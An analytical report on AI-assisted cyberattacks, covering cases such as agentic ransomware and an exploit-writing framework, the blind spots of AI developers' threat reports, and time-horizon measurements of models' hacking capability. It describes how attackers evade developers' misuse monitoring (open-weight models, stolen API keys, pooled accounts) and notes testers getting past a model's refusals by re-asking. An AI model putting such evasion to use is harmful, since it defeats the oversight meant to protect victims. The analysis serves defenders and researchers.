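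People did more of the work than headlines about self-running ransomware suggested. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that the researchers never saw it steal. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, which would mean that much of the hardest part was done before the agent started.

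Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) go further than Clark did. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, they describe the operation as performed "entirely by an LLM", which leaves out the human role.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, objected to accounts that overlooked the human operator. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying that the operator seemed unskilled because they had an agent encrypt a system without making sure it kept the key. Walton also said that the operator gave no bitcoin address, which conflicts with Clark's account. Analysts at the security firm ZeroFox considered code from autonomous agents unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that do not work, and they had not yet seen packaged toolkits for such attacks on sale.

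These criticisms weaken the claim that AI can run a ransomware business, but they strengthen the evidence that it lets less skilled people carry out attacks. If the operator was an amateur, then someone with little expertise used AI to destroy a production database, which harmed the victim even if the attacker earned nothing.

Failing to earn money did not stop this operator, who later used a second ransomware program, ENCFORGE, in the same environment, according to *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026). Such failures might still limit how often these attacks happen, because criminals have little reason to repeat an attack that does not pay. Sysdig had seen no other victims at the time of Clark's interview with CyberScoop.

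### exploit_agent (November 2026)

Like the FortiGate attacker, the operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed to the internet, and Google's analysts found it. The software on the server was connected to several language models, including frontier models and models that ran locally. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the software continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix. When it identified the flaw behind a fix, it automatically wrote and launched an exploit.

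People built or installed the system and gave it access to the models. Its settings file contained a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". According to Otto, the operators are described as Russian-speaking because of comments like this, and Google's analysts did not name a group or a state. Data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

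Google's Kelli Vanderlee said in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the result more cautiously as an "attempted break-in".

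The server held data stolen from victims, so at least one break-in had succeeded. But some of the data could have come from the other attack scripts on the server, and Google has not said which break-ins the unattended system carried out.

JadePuffer had seemed to be the first autonomous attack four months earlier. In that case, a person chose the victim and apparently supplied a password, whereas exploit_agent found new ways in by itself as vendors published fixes. Google said "not yet" in September, two months after Clark's post, so its analysts either had not seen the JadePuffer attack themselves or did not count it.

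Google's own analysts raised the main objection to treating exploit_agent as a great leap, which is that unrestricted agents leave a noisy trail and some of their exploits fail. Noise is a serious weakness against an organisation that watches its systems closely and can react in time, but it matters less against a small, unmonitored website or in an attack that is over within minutes.

Attackers moved quickly against PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, in August 2026. Researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in its software within a day of their disclosure. Three days later, the monitoring firm GreyNoise Intelligence was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are thought to have used language models too. In one victim's network, they gained full administrator control within minutes of getting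 in.

Vendors have already fixed the flaws that exploit_agent attacks. Riley reports that Google's analysts think targeting such flaws may be the more efficient approach, because a published fix gives the model a limited amount of code to examine. The attacker's gain then depends on how quickly owners install the fix.

If half of the remaining vulnerable sites install a fix each week, about 91% are still open to attack after one day and 25% after two weeks. An attacker who has a working exploit on the first day can reach 3.6 times as many sites as one who needs two weeks to exploit the same flaw. This advantage would largely disappear if most owners installed fixes automatically within hours.

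### Speed, scale, access or something new

The ratings in the table are judgements about how well the published evidence on each case supports the four forms of uplift. A "weak" rating can mean that the effect was small or that it was poorly documented. A new method alone does not count in the last column.

| Case | Speed | Scale | Less-skilled attackers | Something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Moderate | Strong | Weak | None |
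| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Moderate | Moderate | None | None |
| FortiGate firewalls | Weak | Moderate | Strong | None |
| Criminal zero-day | Weak | None | Weak | Weak |
| Six-hour credential theft | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
| JadePuffer | Moderate | None | Moderate | None |
| exploit_agent | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is strongest for speed, because investigators can measure it from timestamps. Scale is harder to judge because it requires estimating how many people the same work would have needed by hand. The best evidence of scale is the extortion campaign, in which one person affected at least 17 organisations. In principle, exploit_agent could attack far more, but without a count of its victims, the evidence for scale remains weak.

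To show that AI helped a less-skilled attacker, investigators have to establish how skilled the person was, which they usually infer from the attacker's mistakes. That inference is unreliable when an AI agent does the work. The lost key in the JadePuffer case may reflect an amateur's ignorance, or a model's error that a competent operator failed to catch. The FortiGate case is better evidence because Amazon's analysts also had the attacker's notes, which record what happened when the AI's plans stopped working.

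In three of the seven cases, the attackers also used, or would have needed, passwords that they guessed or obtained some other way. The FortiGate attacker used weak ones, JadePuffer's agent had an administrator's, and the zero-day would not have worked without one. Basic precautions would therefore have blocked or limited much of this activity. The uplift could still be large, because many organisations do not take those precautions and AI makes it easier to find and attack them.

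There is little evidence that attackers have used AI for new kinds of attack. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concluded in mid-2026 that attackers used language models to work faster but rarely for novel attacks. The most plausible exception is a later system, exploit_agent, because it watches for fixes and launches attacks without waiting for instructions. But a large enough team could do the same work by hand, so for now the system is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that it makes new kinds possible.

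## What can a threat report see, and what does it miss?

The seven attacks that went furthest beyond routine use were discovered in different ways. Anthropic followed two in the records of its own model. Mandiant traced one from a victim's network, Google's analysts recognised one from an attack script, and Sysdig's researchers probably caught one in a decoy. The other two were discovered because the attackers had left their servers open to the internet.

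An attack that leaves no trace the analysts can see never gets into a report. For about two years the reports described little beyond productivity gains, which was reassuring only if the analysts would have missed few serious attacks.

### How analysts put a report together

Analysts at an AI company start with its logs, which record what each account asked the model and what the model did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how Anthropic turned its logs into data. Automated safeguards and company investigators identified accounts that broke Anthropic's rules on hacking, and Anthropic banned those accounts. It then summarised what each one had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations from 832 accounts over the year to March 2026.

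Logs are the best evidence of what attackers want and which tasks they give to AI. Analysts can read the attacker's own request, which often names the target. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. An investigator examining a break-in afterwards could hardly produce these figures, because a finished program seldom shows who or what wrote it.

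A developer usually cannot see what a user does after a conversation ends. If a user copies a phishing email out of a chatbot, the developer cannot see whether the user sent it or whether anyone clicked. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists had asked Gemini for help with articles and other material, but that its analysts had not found any of the resulting material in circulation. For the same reason, a rise in Anthropic's risk scores does not necessarily mean a rise in harm. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

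Agents have let developers see more of an attack, because when an agent runs commands on a victim's network, the developer's logs contain part of the break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a French-speaking political activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. The profiles from 2024 contain nothing so specific. Some of the change in threat reports since then may therefore come from developers seeing more of each attack as attackers hand more of the work to monitored agents.

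Some of what investigators read in logs is only the attacker's own claim. In the same report, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a propaganda case with the same problem. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. OpenAI could therefore see little of the work beyond the operators' own account of it, and people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

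Investigations of breached victims have nearly the opposite strengths. Incident responders, the specialists an organisation calls in after a break-in, examine its systems to work out how the attackers entered, what they took and when. They can establish that the organisation was actually harmed, but they often cannot tell whether AI was involved, because a fluent phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. They also see only victims who notice the attack and ask for help, which leaves out many small organisations.

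The third source is captured malware. If a program calls a language model while it runs, analysts can find the instructions it sends and sometimes identify the exact model. Google's analysts found both in PromptSpy, an Android spying program first identified by the security firm ESET. PromptSpy sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns.

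When malware does not call a model, analysts have to judge from the style of the code whether a model wrote it. Two programs that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations contained long stretches of filler code. One checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, and the other had comments pointing out which blocks were unused. Google's analysts concluded that the attackers had used a model to write the filler in order to disguise the programs. An attacker who deletes the comments removes much of the evidence. Analysts also cannot tell from the code how many victims a program has had, or how long a person would have needed to write it.

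Analysts can see more of an operation by combining sources. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments and also stole data from hotel guests over the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, so the two companies had each seen part of the same activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) begins with some AI-generated social media posts and goes on to describe a much broader operation built around a website of copied academic work. It reports the AI activity and the non-AI activity under separate headings. Reports on hacking would be more useful for judging uplift if they also separated the two.

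Analysts cannot observe the same attacker working without AI in any source. Anthropic tries to assess uplift in its September report, but its investigators have to estimate what the attackers would have needed without AI. They write that several of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is the informed opinion of experts, who did not observe a comparable group doing the work by hand.

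### The chain from attack to publication

Before an attack can appear in an AI developer's report, four things have to happen. The attacker has to use a model that a company watches. The company has to detect the misuse. Its investigators have to identify what they are looking at, which may mean connecting scattered requests to one operation. Finally, the company has to decide to publish. The chance that a given attack appears in print, its visibility, is the product of the four:

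V = P(watched) × P(detected) × P(identified) × P(published)

Each chance applies only to attacks that have passed the earlier steps. Nobody knows the real values, but suppose they are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. None of these is especially low, but their product is 0.05, so only 5% of serious attacks would appear in a report.

Suppose a year passes with no published case. Under the high-uplift hypothesis, attackers carried out 20 serious operations with AI that year. Under the low-uplift hypothesis, they carried out two. If each operation has an independent 5% chance of being published, the probability that none is published is 0.95^20, or about 36%, under high uplift and 0.95^2, or about 90%, under low uplift. A year with no published case is therefore about 2.5 times as likely under low uplift. A reader who began the year thinking the hypotheses equally likely should end it about 72% confident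 in low uplift, which is a fairly small change.

If each operation had a 30% chance of being seen, an absence of reports would be very strong evidence that there were two operations rather than twenty. Twenty operations would all stay hidden with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, and two would both stay hidden with probability 49%, so the absence of reports is about 600 times more likely if there were only two.

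| Invented visibility | Chance of silence with 20 operations | Chance of silence with 2 operations | Ratio in favour of low uplift | Confidence in low uplift, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 10% | 12% | 81% | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| 30% | 0.08% | 49% | about 600 to 1 | 99.8% |

Two people can therefore read the same uneventful reports, reason correctly, and disagree about uplift because they disagree about visibility.

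The example also assumes that each operation's chance of appearing is independent of the others, but criminals copy each other's tools and habits. Suppose the 30% is an average of two equally likely situations. In one, serious attackers use watched models and 60% of their operations appear. In the other, they have all moved to models that nobody watches, and none of their operations appears. The chance of silence is then just over 50% with 20 operations and 58% with two. The ratio falls from about 600 to 1 to less than 1.2 to 1, so a reader learns almost nothing from silence about how many operations there were.

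A published case can be more informative than the absence of one. If each operation independently has a 5% chance of appearing in a report, the chance of at least one published case is 64% with 20 operations and about 10% with two. If 20 operations represents high uplift and two represents low uplift, a published case favours high uplift by more than 6 to 1, provided that the case is genuine and as serious as the publisher believes.

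Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a company improves its filters so that it detects 80% of misuse instead of 40%, the expected number of published cases doubles even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which better detection alone would not obviously explain.

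The little published evidence on how much any one firm sees is a good reason not to assume that one company sees most attacks. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study by Bouwman and colleagues that compared the indicators of compromise two leading commercial firms supplied for the same 22 threat actors. The two lists had marginal or no overlap. If each firm had independently found half of an actor's traces, about half of one firm's list would also have been on the other's. Either at least one firm was seeing a small fraction of the traces, or the two were looking in very different places. Defenders seem to know this, as they use 7.7 providers on average, according to a finding cited in the same paper. The study compared internet addresses and file fingerprints rather than whole operations, so its results can't supply a number for the chain.

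Academic datasets have the same problem because researchers often build them from the same reports. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) used techniques documented in MITRE ATT&CK and acknowledges that its data contain only what experts identified and reported. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) relied on public reports and warns of possible selection bias, but notes that commercial alternatives often draw on a single provider's data.

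### Attacks that never reach the logs

The simplest way to avoid a developer's investigators is to run an open-weight model on one's own computer. The developer then has no logs, no account to ban and no case to write up. Open-weight models are less capable than frontier models, but they may be good enough for an attacker who wants phishing emails or simple scripts. Attackers who expect companies to be looking for them have the most reason to switch, and they may also be the most capable. If so, anyone relying on developers' logs would underestimate how serious misuse is as well as how much of it there is.

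OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial services, and the activist in Anthropic's September report had agents that checked findings from several models. One developer may then see a request to translate a letter, while another sees a request to tidy up a script. Each might correctly record a routine productivity gain without knowing that the two requests belonged to one attack.

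Attackers also disguise who is using the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that one Chinese-linked group had tried to use a script to open premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling can mix many people's requests so that no single account shows a suspicious pattern. Google's analysts think developers can counter this by looking for the network traces of the pooling services.

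Stolen API keys make attackers even harder to identify. Companies that build software on a commercial model identify themselves to the developer with an API key, a secret code that also determines who pays. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the requests appear in the logs under an innocent customer's account. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. A criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

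Black-market sellers also resell access to AI models. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' passwords. An attacker who says in a captured chat that Claude did the work could therefore be wrong about the model.

Clumsy attackers, such as the two who left their servers exposed, are easier to catch whichever AI model they use, so they would dominate the published cases even if skilled attackers used AI just as much. This could partly explain investigators' impression that AI mostly helps clumsy people, though that impression may also be partly right.

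### What gets chosen for publication

Besides undercounting cases, a threat report can make AI misuse look more dramatic than it usually is through the cases it includes. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In most of the hacking cases it chose, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. Among the 832 accounts, a much broader group, only one in fifteen used Claude to move through a network. The periods and measures differ, so the two cannot be compared exactly, but a reader who took the September cases as normal would badly overestimate how dramatic ordinary misuse is. The 832 accounts were also a selected subset of the banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to classify them.

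Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* that security firms publish free reports mainly as marketing for paid intelligence and protection. That would lead firms to favour reporting attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a well-known attacker. A researcher at one such firm told Maschmeyer and his colleagues that an attack "needs to be something unique" to make it into a public report. Firms would also neglect attacks on civil society groups, such as charities, activists and independent journalists, because these groups cannot afford their products.

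To test this, they collected all the public reports on targeted digital attacks that they could find from 2009 to 2018. Of the 700 reports, 629 came from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Of those, 22 made it their main subject, 30 gave it limited analysis and 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although independent researchers had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

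Commercial firms also focused on a few states when they reported attacks on civil society. In 35 of the 40 cases where they named a state behind the attack, it was China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

The 13% figure alone does not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The case studies are better evidence. APT28, a Russian military intelligence hacking group, appeared in 57 commercial reports. In one of its phishing campaigns, civil society made up 21% of the targets, close behind governments at 24%. A security firm that studied another campaign put civil society's share at 36%. Yet only 15 of the 57 reports mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports measure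 different things, but one would expect most reports to mention activists and journalists if they were targeted this often.

A second case was a cheap phishing campaign against Tibetan activists, which independent researchers thought had cost about $1,000. No commercial firm reported on the campaign, but one published a report on the same attackers six months later, after their methods had become more sophisticated.

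Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that their data cannot show why firms left these attacks out. The independent reports are not a neutral standard, since the centres that write them concentrate on civil society. Deibert, a co-author, directs the best known of these centres, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. The study also ended before any AI company had published a threat report. Still, the pattern is strong, and the commercial pressure behind it remains.

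The same preferences would distort reporting on AI misuse. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry makes better marketing material than ten thousand AI-written phishing emails to dental practices, even if the emails do more damage in total. Reports chosen this way would exaggerate how often AI runs attacks by itself and understate the uplift from ordinary work done in greater volume. We don't know which error is larger, so there is no simple rule for correcting an estimate of total uplift.

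Security vendors have an obvious interest in alarming customers. Google's announcement of its November findings, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), comes close to the formula that Maschmeyer and colleagues describe, in which a report presents a threat and then the product that deals with it.

AI developers have more mixed incentives, since they want their safeguards to look effective. In August 2025, Anthropic described its safety measures as "generally effective" in a report on criminals who had got past them. In its September 2026 report, the company said it had found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to the safeguards on them. This is good news if its detection works well on those models, but weak detection could also explain why it found none.

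Developers may also benefit from stories in which their models do impressive things, and Anthropic's account of AI closing the gap between lone attackers and states is partly a claim about how good the models are. But publishing a case means admitting that the company's product helped a criminal, which is a reason to keep quiet. Together, these incentives favour publishing cases in which a powerful model was misused and the company caught the culprit over cases in which a customer or journalist noticed the misuse first. There are exceptions, such as the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic says it found through a tip from an outside research group.

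Sometimes a report's subject affects the publisher's business interests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, spreading claims that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The finding may be correct, but because OpenAI depends on such data centres, outsiders can reasonably wonder whether the company would have given the same prominence to a campaign in favour of building them.

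Statements against a publisher's interest deserve extra weight. Google sells security products and would have gained attention by announcing an autonomous attack early, so its repeated statements that it had not yet seen one were fairly credible evidence of what its analysts knew. They were weaker evidence of whether such attacks had happened elsewhere.

### The defenders' case

Threat reports are still valuable to people who protect networks because they are the only evidence that comes from real attackers, with real victims and something to lose. A laboratory test can show that an agent is able to break into a system, but not that a criminal gang has started using one. Maschmeyer and colleagues criticize public threat reporting but also describe it as essential for practitioners and potential victims.

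Selection effects undermine claims about proportions and trends, such as "most attackers now use agents", but not the claim that a particular attack took place. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that such attacks never happen, however unusual the case and whatever the publisher's motives.

A security team rarely needs a representative sample to learn which attacks it could face next and how to respond. In October 2026, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* advised organisations on dealing with intruders who use agent frameworks, the software that lets a model run attack tools. That advice is useful to an organisation facing such an intruder even if only a small share of attackers use these frameworks.

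Incident response is the best answer to the problem of unwatched models because it does not depend on which model the attacker used. AI developers cannot see an attacker who uses an open-weight model, but the attacker still leaves traces in the victim's network. Suppose that developers' logs lead to published reports on 5% of serious operations, and that incident response independently does the same for 5% of all serious operations. Combined visibility is then almost 10%, and a year without reports favours low uplift by more than 6 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. More importantly, attackers could no longer hide all their operations by moving to unwatched models. Responders would still have to recognise that AI had been involved, which will be harder if attackers learn to remove the chatty comments and other oddities that have so far revealed its use.

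## How are cyber capability trends measured and extended?

People who test AI models choose the tasks, run the models themselves and know which attempts succeeded, so they don't have to wait for an attacker to make a mistake. It is harder to turn those results into a rate of progress. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60%, the improvement could be large or small, depending on how hard the newly completed tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, addressed this problem by rating a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. AISI and others have since applied the method to hacking.

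### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Testers start by collecting tasks of different lengths whose results a computer can check. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study by the non-profit Lyptus Research, lists seven sets of hacking tasks. The shortest are commands that an expert can type in five seconds, and the longest are contest problems that take nearly seven hours. A task's length has to come from difficulty rather than repetition. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 1,000 maths problems of an hour each count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, trying a common password on a million login pages is a short task, although it can do a lot of damage.

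The testers then need to know how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a live hacking contest in which almost 4,000 teams solved at least one challenge. Contest times come from many people working under real pressure, but the best teams finish much sooner than average ones, so the result depends on which teams the testers use for comparison.

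Testers run a model through a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and returns the results to it. METR runs six attempts at every task, within limits on time and tokens, and its staff review any passing attempt that looks suspicious.

A model's chance of success usually falls as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. One way to write it is

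p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a human expert, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The testers choose the values of H₅₀ and b that best match the passes and failures. To find the 80% horizon, they look for the length at which the curve gives 80%, which is

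H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 4^(1/b)

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a b of 1 succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If b were 2, its success rate would fall more steeply as tasks get longer, and its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve an AISI task that might take an expert about 12 hours. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

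The last step is to compare models released at different dates. If the horizon grows exponentially, then

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so testers fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and read the doubling time off its slope. METR's original study found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

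METR trusts the slope of its trend line more than any one model's horizon. If its tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which moves the line up without making it steeper.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In its first trends report, AISI found that the 50% horizon for cyber tasks had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, meaning progress might have been faster. Its November 2025 estimate was also eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability.

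By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon had fallen to 4.7 months. The estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The fit uses few models, so AISI checked whether the result depended on any one of them. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

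GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored well above both trends in spring 2026. AISI could not tell whether these scores were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

METR's software results are similar. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR has since updated its work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

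Lyptus Research provides a separate estimate for hacking. Its founder, Sean Peters, tried the method on five sets of hacking tasks in June 2025 and reported a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the time (Peters, 2025). For the later Lyptus study, his group recruited ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Two models from early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

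Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, or more than two years at the rate Lyptus measured. The two sets of models were much closer together in time than that, so most of the difference must come from changes in the tasks, the human times or the way Peters and his colleagues ran the models. Yet the doubling times hardly differ, which illustrates why METR trusts the slope more than the level.

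| Tester and date of estimate | Tasks | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | Since 2019 | 6.8 months | 3.4 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Software | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Probably since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
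| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

All the estimates for recent years have horizons doubling in less than half a year. They are not fully independent, because all three groups use METR's method on many of the same models, and METR's software tasks include some on cybersecurity. If short, checkable tasks overstate progress, all the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

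### Attacks on simulated networks

Each task behind AISI's cyber trend is self-contained and tests a particular skill. AISI uses its cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine those skills over a long attack. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

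OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens per attempt, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget. AISI found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. The best single attempt reached step 22.

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. That difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would get at least six about 18% of the time by chance.

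AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

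AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The sample is also small, so 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even that rate would be a large increase from zero.

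A cyber range can show that models have crossed a level of difficulty, but it measures their rate of progress poorly. Its steps differ in difficulty, so completing 20 steps instead of 10 does not mean that a model is twice as capable. Scores also stay near zero until models approach the required level and then rise quickly to 100%, as they did within one generation of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. AISI does not use its ranges to estimate time horizons because it has too few.

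Once models succeed every time, testers can still compare how much time and money a successful run takes. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A table of success rates would not have shown this roughly 60% drop in cost, because both models could already do the task.

Testers can also avoid a fixed ceiling by giving models real software, which will probably never run out of hard problems. The security firm Irregular did this with GPT-6 Astra, which found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that some of the flaws were in widely used programs and mobile systems, and that successful runs cost much less than with the older model. But nobody knows how many flaws a program contains or how long an expert would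 take to find them, so these results are hard to plot on a time-horizon chart.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed model each one matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 of AISI's self-contained tasks, but on the cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus put the lag at about 5.7 months.

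If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind has between 36% and 55% of the frontier horizon. That is enough for many tasks, and the model may cost less to use. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who got past V4-Pro's refusals on some tasks by asking again a few times.

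No open-weight model in AISI's comparison matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the 4-to-7-month lag it found applies to the frontier before those two models' jump in capability. At the same lag, open-weight equivalents would have arrived between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the jump. The range results are weaker evidence than the results on shorter tasks because they come from fewer tests.

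### Extending the line

Small differences in the doubling time become large when someone extends the trend. If the trend starts from the 16-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the formula gives, after one year,

- with D = 8 months: 16 × 2^(12/8) = 45 minutes
- with D = 4.7 months: 16 × 2^(12/4.7) = 94 minutes

| Time after the start | Horizon at 8-month doubling | Horizon at 4.7-month doubling | Ratio |
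|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 2 hours | 9 hours | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 6 hours | 54 hours | 8.9 |

AISI estimated the two rates three months apart. If the trend continues for three years, the slower rate leads to tasks that take an expert most of a day, and the faster rate leads to tasks that take more than a working week.

The narrower range of doubling times that AISI found by dropping one model at a time also produces forecasts that diverge quickly. After two years, a doubling time of 5.0 months gives a horizon of 7.4 hours, and 4.1 months gives 15.4 hours. This range reflects only the effect of leaving out one model, not other sources of error.

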